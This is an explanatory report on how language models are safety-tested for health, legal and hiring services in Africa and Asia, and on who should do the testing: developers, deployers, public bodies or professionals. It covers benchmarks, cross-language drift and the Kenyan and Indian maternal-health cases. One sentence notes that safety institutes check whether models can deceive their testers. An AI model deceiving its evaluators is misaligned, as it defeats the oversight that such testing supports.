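# Who tests language models for safety in African and Asian health, legal and hiring services

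## What it means to show that a model is safe for a particular place

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to reply to what people type. Clinics, charities, law offices, courts and employers in Africa and Asia now use these models to answer patients, draft filings and sort job applications. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and these companies largely design the safety tests for their own models.

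The panel also found that evidence on the effects of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture and 12 per cent of questions about Ethiopian culture. Ignorance of Ethiopian customs can become a safety failure when, for example, a model advises a pregnant woman in Addis Ababa on what to eat during a religious fast.

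### From the developer to the person affected

Several parties usually handle a model before it affects anyone. The developer trains it and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer, such as a clinic chain or a charity, builds it into a service. A professional user, such as a nurse, a lawyer or a recruiter, reads the output and decides what to do with it. That decision affects a patient, litigant or job applicant, who usually chose neither the developer, the deployer nor the professional.

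A good example from health is PROMPTS, a text-message service that the nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs for pregnant women in Kenya. According to IDRC, a Canadian research funder that has backed the service, a woman typically enrols at her first antenatal visit, receives messages about what to expect, and can text back questions. Software answers simple questions, such as those about food, and passes anything that looks serious to a trained agent. Jacaranda also built a Swahili model for the service, so it does part of the developer's work.

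In law the chain is often shorter. An advocate asks a general chatbot for judgments on a point of land law and copies the answer into a filing. Nobody has built a service around the model, so there is no deployer between the developer and the advocate. The judge is a second professional user, and the client is harmed if a cited judgment does not exist.

Hiring can add a step between the model and the person it affects. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Dias describes Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company that sells AI tools for human resources to customers in Southeast Asia. Those customers have their own recruiters, and an applicant may never learn that a model was used in the decision.

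### Assurance and its tools

Assurance means assessing whether an AI system deserves trust for a given use, and reporting the result to those who rely on it. Most of the practitioners Dias interviewed in Africa, Asia and Latin America said that people there speak of "responsible AI" or "AI compliance" rather than "assurance".

The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with rules for scoring the answers. It allows anyone to compare models on equal terms, though running one can be expensive. Running Stanford's HELM benchmark on 30 models took about 17 million queries, $38,001 for access to the commercial models, and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the rest. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. They may find failures that no benchmark lists, but because they search for failures deliberately, their results don't measure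 how often ordinary users will encounter them.

An audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, either as a new evaluation or as a check on the owner's. In a classic case that Nandi describes, the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for many names and compared the advertisements. Those suggesting an arrest record were 25 per cent more likely to appear beside names that sounded Black. Paired audits of hiring models follow the same logic. The researcher changes one detail of an application, such as the surname, and compares the ratings.

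A randomised trial comes closest to measuring harm and benefit directly, because it compares what happens to people with and without the service. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes a trial of PROMPTS that enrolled 6,139 pregnant women from 40 health facilities in eight Kenyan counties. The trial tested the whole package of reminders, helpdesk and feedback forms, in the version then running, so its result alone cannot show whether any one component helps or harms.

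Certification shows only that a product or organisation meets set requirements. The best-known international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for policies and procedures. It does not specify the measurements that would show a model to be within acceptable risk (MLCommons, 2026), so a company could be certified without ever having tried its product in Hausa. MLCommons has an interest in pointing out this gap because it offers a testing programme to fill it, but it is right about the standard.

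The last step is monitoring after launch. Pratt, reporting on a workshop of assurance professionals, writes that clients request this service least. Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute because, as *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes, their compilers draw mostly on English-language news, and so under-record harm to people in remote places.

### The claim, written out

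Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long called the document that pulls such evidence together a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) cite a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". They criticise AI developers for borrowing the term while arguing mainly about the moment of release. In the older industries, the argument starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, and engineers use "paper safety" as a derogatory term for a case written only to confirm a decision. The paper is about catastrophic risks from frontier models, but the definition also applies reasonably well to a model used in a maternity ward.

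For a language model in a service, the claim to prove runs like this:

Showing that a model is safe for a particular place means showing that a specific version of it causes harm no more often than a stated rate when it is used in a specific service, in a specific language and for a specific task, with a specific person checking its output.

The sentence is clumsy, but every part of it is necessary. The United Nations panel also insists on evaluating the deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, and not just the model.

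A good safety record for the software that Jacaranda added to its helpdesk in 2019 would not cover the main new danger in the version completed in 2024. According to IDRC, the 2019 software sorted messages by urgency and sent pre-written replies, while the 2024 version uses a language model. The older software could pick the wrong reply, but it could not invent one, as a language model can. The languages and place of use are changing too. eHealth Africa, Jacaranda's partner in Nigeria, reports that the model now also converses in Hausa and Yoruba, and that the teams are adapting the helpdesk and its messages for Nigerian mothers.

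The most common omission is a stated rate of dangerous advice. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) put 100 maternal-health questions to a model that the Nigerian organisation HelpMum had adapted, and found it 4.9 per cent better overall than the base model. This comparison does not show how often the adapted model gives dangerous advice, and the researchers call for rigorous validation before clinical use.

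### A worked example

Suppose a charity in northern Nigeria runs a text line for pregnant women who write in Hausa. A model marks each message as urgent or routine, answers the routine ones, and passes the urgent ones to a nurse, who phones the woman. The charity wants to claim that the line treats no more than one emergency in 200 as routine. Its only evidence is that the developer reports a high score for the model on an English benchmark of medical exam questions.

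| Part of the claim | On the invented line | What the English score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The version now answering messages | Something, if the developer tested that same version |
| Service | The charity's instructions and guidelines; short texts that leave out details | Nothing; the developer tested the model alone |
| Language | Hausa, often mixed with English | Nothing directly |
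| Task | Spotting danger signs in a message | Part of it: the model knows the signs when an English question lays them out |
| Person checking | A nurse who sees only messages marked urgent | Nothing |
| Rate | At most one missed emergency in 200 | Nothing; average accuracy on examination questions is a different quantity |

A nurse who sees only the cases a model has marked urgent can correct false alarms, but missed emergencies never reach her. Her presence should therefore not be reassuring.

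*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of better evidence. It describes a real WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women in India, similar to the invented one. The team's partners wrote 150 patient profiles, experts graded each for urgency, and the team tested the whole safety system on matching queries in English, Hindi and Assamese. The system escalated every immediate emergency in English but failed to escalate one in Hindi and three in Assamese.

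This is the right kind of test, but it is too small to support a miss rate like one in 200. The published figures imply about 45 immediate emergencies in each language. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* emergencies is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So seeing no misses in 45 English emergencies is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 per cent. To support one in 200, the charity would need to see no misses in about 600 emergencies. The sample is also too small for firm conclusions about Assamese, since the difference between no misses and three in 45 could easily be luck.

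The charity also needs to make a claim about false alarms, because it could satisfy a claim about missed emergencies alone by sending every woman to hospital. In the Indian test, the system escalated 24 of 180 queries that needed no escalation and missed a fifth of the cases that needed same-day care.

The Indian service shows how quickly the "version" in a claim can go out of date. The team's offline experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to write the answers, but the service went live in January 2026 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change matters for safety as well as style, because 160 of the system's 263 escalations in the test came from a check made after the model had drafted an answer. Jha and colleagues do monitor the live service every week. They also randomly assigned about 30,000 users to the new assistant or an older one, and those with the new assistant sent 1.57 times as many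 substantive messages. The researchers describe this as a finding about engagement, and whether anyone's health improved remains open.

### Three different gaps

The complaint that nobody has properly tested a model for Nigeria or Nepal can mean three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes nobody has run the test. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 safety resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. The charity running the hypothetical helpline therefore has no score based on such material for how its model responds when a woman says in Hausa that she wants to hurt herself, and somebody has to write that test.

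More often, someone has tested the model, but under different conditions. A developer may report having evaluated a model "across N languages". Onuoha and colleagues show that, for any one language, this can mean a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by a single person. In one project that used the same process for Hausa and Swahili, only the Swahili translations met the project's own quality threshold. A test can also use the right language but cover a different danger. Kenya's AI Safety Institute contributed Swahili material to an international test of AI agents, but that test covered fraud and leaks of private information, so it does not show that models are safe in Swahili more generally.

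*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test's technical adequacy, which is its rigour and scale, from its contextual validity, which is its fit to the setting it is meant to inform. A rigorous, large-scale test can still fit that setting poorly. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, the filters that developers place around models to block harmful content scored highest in English, at up to 98.56 out of 100. The paper calls such scores a "deceptive ceiling". Fixing this means running the test again under local conditions, and translating it may not be enough. A widely used American bias benchmark, for instance, has no category for caste.

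In another case, somebody has run the right test but nobody has a duty to act on the result, so more benchmarks would not help. Suppose the charity's nurses review a month of messages, find that the model misses emergencies in Hausa, and write to the developer. Unless a contract or law requires it to act, the developer may do nothing. The United Nations panel says that without independent assessment, safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Most developing countries have no AI-specific law that requires assurance, and one practitioner Dias interviewed said that the companies doing it there are mainly those with foreign clients, under pressure from foreign rules.

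*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) explains this last problem well. A transparency report is a reasonable tool where courts, data-protection authorities and the press can act on what it discloses, but it doesn't work where they can't. But Orembo's broader category of "deployment risks" includes both a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested and a welfare system that offers no appeal. A local test could catch a bad translation, such as the one the United Nations panel reports from Tigrinya, in which "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides", but it could not give people a right to appeal welfare decisions.

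### Uneven evidence, unlike countries

Health has the strongest evidence, including randomised trials, tests that local clinicians helped to write, and studies of Kenyan clinicians working with an AI adviser. In law, the evidence is mostly court documents in which a judge discovered that a cited judgment did not exist. These documents show that the failure happens but not how often, since nobody counts the errors that lawyers caught in time or that judges missed. In hiring, researchers have mainly tested models with invented applications that differ in a surname or a marker of caste. Such experiments are good at isolating a cause, but an employer's working system, with its own settings and recruiters, may behave differently.

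The countries differ at least as much as the sectors. Dias uses "Global South" for emerging markets and developing economies, defending the term because many of them share a history of colonialism and dependence, but concedes that the group is varied. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, prefers "Global Majority". Neither label shows whether a test result from one country holds in another. Africa has between 1,500 and 3,000 languages and Southeast Asia about 1,200. About 78 per cent of people in Southeast Asia have internet access, whereas only 38 per cent of Africans had a stable connection in 2024, so many women in one region may be unable to use a WhatsApp assistant that works in the other. A finding from a Nairobi clinic therefore needs as much checking before anyone relies on it in Vientiane as a Boston finding would before use in Nairobi.

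Countries also differ in their capacity to do that checking. China counts as a developing economy on this definition, yet it trains frontier models and hosts about 15 per cent of the world's clusters of AI processors, while most developing countries have none. Okolo describes Southeast Asia as one of the most active regions in AI regulation, but Brunei, Laos, East Timor and Myanmar remain outside the discussion. Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could run its own evaluation institute, because their institutions and infrastructure differ so much, and proposes a shared one under the African Union.

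## Five views on who should test, and when

The developer, a nurse or the government could test the Hausa text line for the charity in northern Nigeria before a woman relies on it. The charity could also open the line next week and watch closely for trouble. Writers on the subject take five positions on which of these should happen, each based on different premises. Hardly anyone holds one of them in pure form, and some people appear below under more than one.

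### Developers, before they offer a model in a market

A charity that finds its model misreading Hausa can rewrite the model's instructions or add a filter, but it usually cannot retrain the model. The developer can, which is one reason for wanting the developer to find the fault first. Another is that if forty organisations build Hausa services on the same model, one thorough test by the developer could spare them forty smaller ones. The test would also protect the advocate who uses the chatbot directly rather than through a deployer's service.

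Moreover, some outputs are faulty wherever a model is used. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* records the argument that when an output is harmful in itself, the development stage is the most efficient place to deal with it. For example, Nigerian guidelines require six months of treatment for tuberculosis, so a model that tells a patient to stop after two months is wrong in every Nigerian clinic, whatever the clinic's workflow.

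Several advocates of multilingual AI hold roughly this view. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) calls on major developers to work with speakers of low-resource languages, those with little digital text to train or test on, and to review their models' output. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Can’t Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* proposes that regulators require separate accuracy and safety figures for each language. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, want companies to publish detailed results and to tell the communities that helped them what has improved. But they don't trust companies to do this alone, so they also ask for independent evaluation by people the companies have not picked.

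Developers have accepted part of the argument. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms signed voluntary commitments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One commitment concerns testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. IANS reports in *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) that the companies will help develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise, and will remain free to choose their tools and methods. A company could keep this commitment and still launch in a language it had never tested. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped that binding agreements would follow, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes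 with the New Delhi Declaration*.

The position's two main attractions conflict. A test serves every deployer only if it is general, and general tests miss a lot of what goes wrong in a particular service. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides information on reproductive health in Tagalog. They argue that, besides testing the model's Tagalog, the questions have to cover reproductive health and reflect the social barriers that women in the Philippines face. Similarly, a health test translated from English into an Indian language may contain few of the questions about tuberculosis that Indian users would ask.

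Developers can do this kind of work. Microsoft and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project built an evaluation suite called Samiksha with India's community health workers, who explained which terms people use and how long they like answers to be. But Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, asked how to repeat it for "thousands of languages and probably millions of different cultural settings". She added that the company must keep testing after release because performance shifts. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the discussion, which took place at the launch of a network of research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

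Even a single language can be hard to define. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, pointed out at the same event that what people speak in Nairobi differs from the Swahili of Mombasa. The hub is building good datasets for 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. Companies won't necessarily build them for the rest. Okolo said in The Star's *When AI fails the language test* (2024) that speakers of low-resource languages offer large companies too little market value.

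The premise that only the developer can change the model also has exceptions. Anyone may download and modify an open-weight model, as HelpMum did for its maternal-health service, and the developer may never learn of the changes. People also compress such models to run on cheap hardware. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested five small models compressed this way on medical questions in Hausa. They conclude that a safety claim based on other languages and other versions of a model is "not false so much as inapplicable".

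Developers' tests are still useful. One of the small models answered a good share of the Hausa questions in Swahili, a fault that almost any Hausa test would have exposed. A general test by the developer can show that a model is unfit for Hausa speakers, but not that the charity's text line is safe.

### Deployers, inside the service

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay in AI Snake Oil, *AI safety is not a model property*, that people on this side of the debate often cite. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their best example is the phishing email, which tricks the reader into following a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop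 a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails.

The essay supports deployer testing less directly than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They set aside people's overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, and say that it makes sense to study models for such harms. They also do not propose that deployers do the testing. A deployer who argues from context needs examples from clinics, courts and offices.

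Rachel Sibande, who works on AI in Africa for the Gates Foundation, described a maternal-health service in Malawi. When a pregnant woman writes in her own language that her waters have broken, she needs to go to a health facility. A literal English translation of her message reads "I have thrown away water". A midwife on the charity's staff would think of that phrase in the first hour of testing, but an engineer in California probably would not.

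Other harms come from outside the model's text. At the launch, Chair asked the audience to imagine a farming service that gives women advice in a male voice, in a community with a lot of violence against women. Chair argued that the service could make an existing problem worse if nobody consulted the women first. The advice might be flawless, and a benchmark that scored only the words would not detect the harm.

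The fullest account of a deployer at work comes from Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), Penda wrote Kenyan disease patterns, local guidelines and its own procedures into the model's instructions. Penda's staff had reviewed 100 outputs from an earlier version and found none harmful, but clinicians had to stop and ask for that version's advice, and few did.

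The next version ran automatically, and a month of use revealed more problems. The tool sometimes failed to trigger, and it raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, though Penda doesn't routinely take children's blood pressure. Clinicians often ignored the red signals because they didn't know how serious a red signal was, so Penda had managers and colleagues coach them. Most of these problems had little to do with medical knowledge, and probably only the deployer could have found them.

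*The factory gate fallacy* makes the point more generally. It warns against leaving all the safety expertise with the organisations that develop AI, because evaluation and monitoring happen largely at and after deployment. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues against the stronger conclusion that model-level work is misplaced. It holds that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the service, and that deciding which belongs where takes skill. That seems right, but many deployers don't have that skill.

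Penda is an unusually capable deployer. It receives nearly half a million visits a year, already ran a programme to train clinicians and check the quality of care, and had financial support from OpenAI for its study. The Nigerian charity may have only one nurse and a part-time programmer. A small text line could take years to collect the roughly 600 emergencies needed to support the charity's claim. If forty charities test separately, each may have a sample too small to show anything, and no charity has much reason to publish an embarrassing result.

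A deployer may also be part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Safe Models* traces some of the most immediate risks to institutions with conflicting incentives and weak oversight. An employer that bought a model to screen 5,000 applications in an afternoon will not be eager to learn that it ranks candidates by caste. This conflict of interest is a good reason both to test inside the organisation and not to leave the organisation in sole charge of the test.

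### Public bodies, alone or together

People who want public testing start from those incentives. At the launch in New Delhi, Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer of the technology services company Cognizant, said, "There is no penalty of not being safe." Banifatemi argued that companies don't count safety as a cost and will not give it enough attention until something obliges them to.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain when a developer has a reason to look for faults. If it discovers that its model gives out dangerous information, it can train the behaviour away and avoid bad press. If it discovers a danger it cannot fix, it has to knowingly release a dangerous model or hold it back, so it is better off not finding out. They were discussing misuse, but the same reasoning applies to a model that is weak in Hausa. A developer could improve the model with enough text and money, but if the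 market is too small to justify the expense, a careful test would only document a fault the company does not intend to fix.

A public body has no sales to lose. It can publish what it finds, test competing products the same way, and let small deployers use the results for free.

Liz Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Orembo argues that transparency reports, risk categories and voluntary commitments work only where somebody can act on them. In Orembo's view, people who draw up AI safety frameworks assume working courts, data-protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and internet, formal jobs that generate records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Without these, the frameworks' tools stop working or cause new harms. A model can therefore pass every test of its dangerous capabilities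 and still hurt people in another country because the institutions there are different.

Orembo also observes that existing AI safety institutes concentrate on whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, deceive their testers or act on their own. Their access to unreleased models depends on voluntary arrangements with developers. Countries outside the network of institutes have little chance to influence what it tests or to examine the systems they import. Orembo thinks Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence, and that joining the network would not be enough.

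The proposal is therefore to create a regional institute under the African Union. It would pool scarce experts and build on the Union's existing Data Policy Framework and Continental AI Strategy. It would include civil society groups, since they often hear about harm long before it appears in an official report.

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal with a different host and duties. They call for an African AI Safety Institute that would test models developed on the continent and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, the most capable of their time. They also want benchmarks in at least 25 African languages, but mainly as part of a warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, so a Hausa benchmark built for that purpose would not help the charity much.

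Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, would put a permanent task force under the Africa AI Council, which an alliance of 40 African countries initiated. Their main argument is that a shared group could start work while countries develop their own, since recommended timetables for building national AI governance run from twelve months to more than twenty-four. Yet they expect the Council, whose purpose is to promote AI for economic growth, to avoid heavy regulation. A tester inside the Council might face a milder version of the pressure that companies face.

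Orembo's diagnosis also raises a problem for Orembo's remedy. Suppose the institute finds that a model misses emergencies in Hausa, and publishes a report. Like any other disclosure, the report can be ignored if no court or regulator acts on it, just as the developer ignored the charity's letter. The institute would provide valuable evidence that is now missing, but it would not impose consequences on the developer.

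Government purchasing may be a partial answer. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, told the New Delhi audience that procurement gives countries in the Global South a way to shape the market, and that the new network would work on procurement guidelines. A health ministry can refuse to buy an untested system without going to court, but its purchasing decisions don't control what private employers buy or which chatbots lawyers subscribe to.

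Governments have conflicts of interest too. They run hospitals and courts, so they would sometimes be testing services they had already announced. Segun and colleagues, who favour a public institute, also describe activists' fears that the authorities in Zimbabwe and Uganda will misuse facial recognition. Most governments would also be starting from very little. An index that Segun and colleagues cite, with data up to November 2023, found evidence of any work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries.

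### The professional who uses the output

A lawyer has to read the judgments she cites, whoever found them for her, and a nurse who looks up a dose in an old textbook remains responsible for the dose. The same should arguably apply when the source is a language model.

Two premises support treating a model's answer as one more source. The first is that the professional sees the case itself, whereas a test can only cover cases of its general kind. A model that gives sound advice 99 times in 100 may be wrong about this child, and the clinician can examine the child. The second is that checking an answer often takes much less time than producing it. Finding a judgment on an obscure point of land law may take an hour, while confirming that a cited one exists may take two minutes. This approach is also practical because these professional duties already exist, so nobody has to found an institute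 first.

OpenAI's account of Penda describes a working example of this idea. AI Consult points out possible errors for the clinician to verify, takes no action itself, and leaves the final decision to the clinician. Penda and OpenAI treat this safeguard as an addition to testing, since they went on to study nearly 40,000 visits.

The protection a professional gives depends on how many of the model's errors they catch. If a model gives dangerous advice in a fraction *e* of cases, and the professional catches a fraction *c* of those, the advice gets through in *e*(1 − *c*) of cases. Suppose a model is dangerously wrong once in 50 answers. If the professional catches nine in ten of these errors, a dangerous answer gets through once in 500 answers. If they catch half, one gets through in every 100. No benchmark of the model can measure *c*, because it depends on the professional.

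The value of *c* may often be low. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median consultation at Penda's clinics lasts 11 minutes, which leaves little time to look things up. The study's expert reviewers judged clinicians' responses to the tool's red alerts unjustified in 71.6 per cent of 1,000 cases, mostly ones where the tool's advice was sound. So clinicians may fail to use good advice as well as to reject bad advice. Gabriel and colleagues add that the worst errors they saw in Hausa were fluent and confident, and that the people most likely to ask a model for medical help are the least able to spot such errors.

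Some errors also never reach anyone who could check them, like the missed emergencies on the Hausa line. A recruiter who reads only the ten applications that a model ranked highest won't discover that it marked down the eleventh because of a surname. For such errors *c* is zero, however careful the professional is. A woman who asks a chatbot directly about her bleeding has no professional to check the answer.

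This position is therefore strongest when the output contains a definite claim that a trained person can look up, such as a legal citation, and weakest when the model selects what that person sees.

### Access first, with monitoring

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya and many other countries, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Across low- and middle-income countries, 60 per cent of people who die from treatable conditions had already reached the health system.

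Agweyu and colleagues cite these figures to explain why they ran a trial, but the figures are also the best argument for not waiting. They show that many people cannot see a doctor, and that many who do reach a clinic get inadequate care. A model could answer people who have nobody else to ask and advise clinical officers who have nobody to consult. It is also cheap, at about four US cents per patient in the trial.

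Someone who puts access first would compare the model with the care people actually receive, and count the harm from delay as well as the harm from errors. They would open the service after basic checks, then have its operators watch it, fix it and close it if things go badly. Long testing before launch also risks producing results only after the deployer has moved to another model.

Hardly anyone seems to defend this view without reservation. OpenAI comes close when it says that the main obstacle is now putting models into practice rather than their capability, but it also calls for rigorous evaluation and further studies of patients. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that sovereignty does not require a country to try and fail to build everything itself before joining the AI market. He was arguing for adopting American technology and against centralised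 global oversight, more than against safety tests. Dias reports that many policymakers in the Global South see regulation as an obstacle to adoption, which amounts to a similar priority. Okumu (2026), a Kenyan surgeon, thinks AI could bridge the gap in primary care, but *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* calls premature celebration the most dangerous moment in a revolution.

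The harm from delay depends on how many errors a tool prevents and how many it causes, which nobody knows at the start. Suppose a tool prevents three serious errors in every 1,000 visits and causes one. For a chain with 40,000 visits a month, about the size of Penda, each month of delay means a net 80 more serious errors. If the tool instead prevents one and causes three, each month of use adds 80. The shortage of doctors shows how much room there is for improvement, but not which of these two kinds of tool a clinic has bought. Agweyu and colleagues found no safety problem with AI Consult, but no significant reduction in treatment failures either.

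The 60 per cent figure can support either side of this argument. It means that a large share of the people at risk would otherwise see a clinical officer rather than go without care, and poor advice from the model could make that officer's care worse. "Better than nothing" is therefore too low a standard for a woman who is already in a clinic, though it is fair for one who has no clinic within reach.

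Testing can also take less time than its opponents fear. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in about twelve weeks, from 22 April to 16 July 2025, and followed each for 14 days. Most of the delay came afterwards: the journal received the paper in December and accepted it the following June. An organisation can also provide access while it tests, as Penda did in its earlier study when it gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. If an organisation cannot train all its staff at once, some have to wait anyway, and choosing them at random creates a comparison group with little extra work.

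Monitoring is the weakest part of the case. To notice harm, someone has to find out what happened to the patient. Eight days after a visit, Penda's staff phone patients who have agreed to be called. If users of a text line share phones or change numbers, its operators may never learn that a woman it reassured died at home. Orembo's point fully applies here, because the places where care is scarcest also tend to have the fewest records, regulators and reporters. Monitoring is therefore likely to catch the least harm in the places where access would do the most good.

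Poor connectivity makes this worse. People far from a clinic often have poor internet, so the models most likely to reach them are the small ones that run offline. Gabriel and colleagues found these models much less accurate in Hausa than in English, and would not let anyone rely on a model below the frontier for clinical guidance in a language until somebody had tested that class of model in that language. A supporter of access first can reply that this rule leaves some people with no help. Whether that is worse than giving them an untested model depends on how often the model would harm them.

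### The questions of fact

A country could in principle combine all five views. Dias comes close to this, giving policymakers the main responsibility for a national system, asking developers and deployers to test more rigorously and open their systems to outsiders, and leaving independent assessors to fill gaps. The views conflict when nobody has run the test, or the result is bad, and someone has to decide whether to open the service anyway. The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk a patient with few alternatives should bear and who may accept it on her behalf, but much of it is about facts.

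1. Do safety results carry over to another language, and from a frontier model to the smaller one that a clinic can run? The more they do, the stronger the case for a single test by the developer.
2. Does a tool that tests well make care safer in a clinic? Putting access first makes sense only if the benefit is large enough for waiting to be costly. If results depend heavily on workflow and coaching, deployers have to do much of the testing.
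3. Can lawyers and judges be relied on to catch the errors? Checking a citation is about as easy as checking gets, so if professionals often fail at it, they are unlikely to do better with a diagnosis.
4. Do existing bias tests find the discrimination that matters locally, for instance by caste? An employer could reuse them if so, and would otherwise need someone to write new ones.
5. Are there enough local data to test with? Without realistic questions in Hausa, and answers that Nigerian clinicians have checked, it hardly matters who has the duty to test.
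6. Can national and regional regulators do the testing? Public testing needs staff, computing power and access to models, and some way of making a company respond to a bad result.
7. Who is able to test, and who answers for harm today? The developer may have the means, the deployer the knowledge and the professional the legal duty, in which case each can reasonably point to the others.

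## Do safety results carry over to the language and the model actually used?

The charity with the Hausa text line has an English exam score for a large model, but a woman in northern Nigeria will write to it in Hausa. The charity may also choose a smaller model because it is cheaper or works offline, and somebody may have trained the model further, perhaps on local medical text. Researchers have measured the effects of changing the language, the model size and the training, though seldom one at a time.

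Much of this work measures correctness drift, the change in a model's accuracy when someone asks it the same question in another language.

### The best models in another language

On exam questions, the leading models now score almost as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, reports its Claude models' scores on a translated general-knowledge test as a percentage of each model's English score. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was at 98.5 per cent in Yoruba, 99.2 in Swahili and Bengali, and 99.4 in Hindi. In October 2025, Anthropic reported 78.9 per cent in Yoruba for Claude Opus 4. The two pages use different translations of the test, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is large.

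Reporting results as a percentage of the English score makes the remaining loss look smaller than it is. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly in English. In Yoruba, a model that keeps 98.5 per cent of that score gets about 11 wrong instead of 10, while one that keeps 87 per cent, as Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 does, gets about 22 wrong. The percentages are Anthropic's own, don't cover Hausa, and come from models run at their highest effort setting, which a charity may not want to pay for.

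Independent medical tests show a similar pattern. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. On the items with fixed answers, five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored on average 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in the lower-resource languages (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). Across all 14 models, scores dropped no more in Thai than in Japanese, so the proprietary models' drop in Swahili and Zulu is probably larger than those averages.

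*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety more directly, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests that arise in the same local situation, in English and ten African languages, including Hausa. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for handling risk in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Its score for language quality differed more, at 86.2 in the African languages and 99.0 in English. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 for handling risk in the African languages and 87.8 in English, so the choice between these two models mattered more than the language. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured Luna, although the researchers also had people check a sample of its verdicts.

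A small drop between languages can also mean that a model already did badly in English. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) has 100 questions about official population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. Each was asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four Nigerian languages. GPT-5.6 answered 28 per cent of the Nigerian questions correctly in English and 29 per cent in Hausa. Claude Opus 5 fell from 28 to 21 per cent, and Grok 4.6 from 29 to 25. The same three models scored between 66 and 79 per cent in English on the British and American versions.

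So GPT-5.6 shows no drift in Hausa on these questions but still gets most of them wrong. Statistics are an extreme case. Afolabi and colleagues asked their best model questions in English about all 54 African countries, and it scored 98 per cent on politics, 96 per cent on culture and 26 per cent on statistics. A model's accuracy on Nigerian treatment guidelines could fall anywhere in that range.

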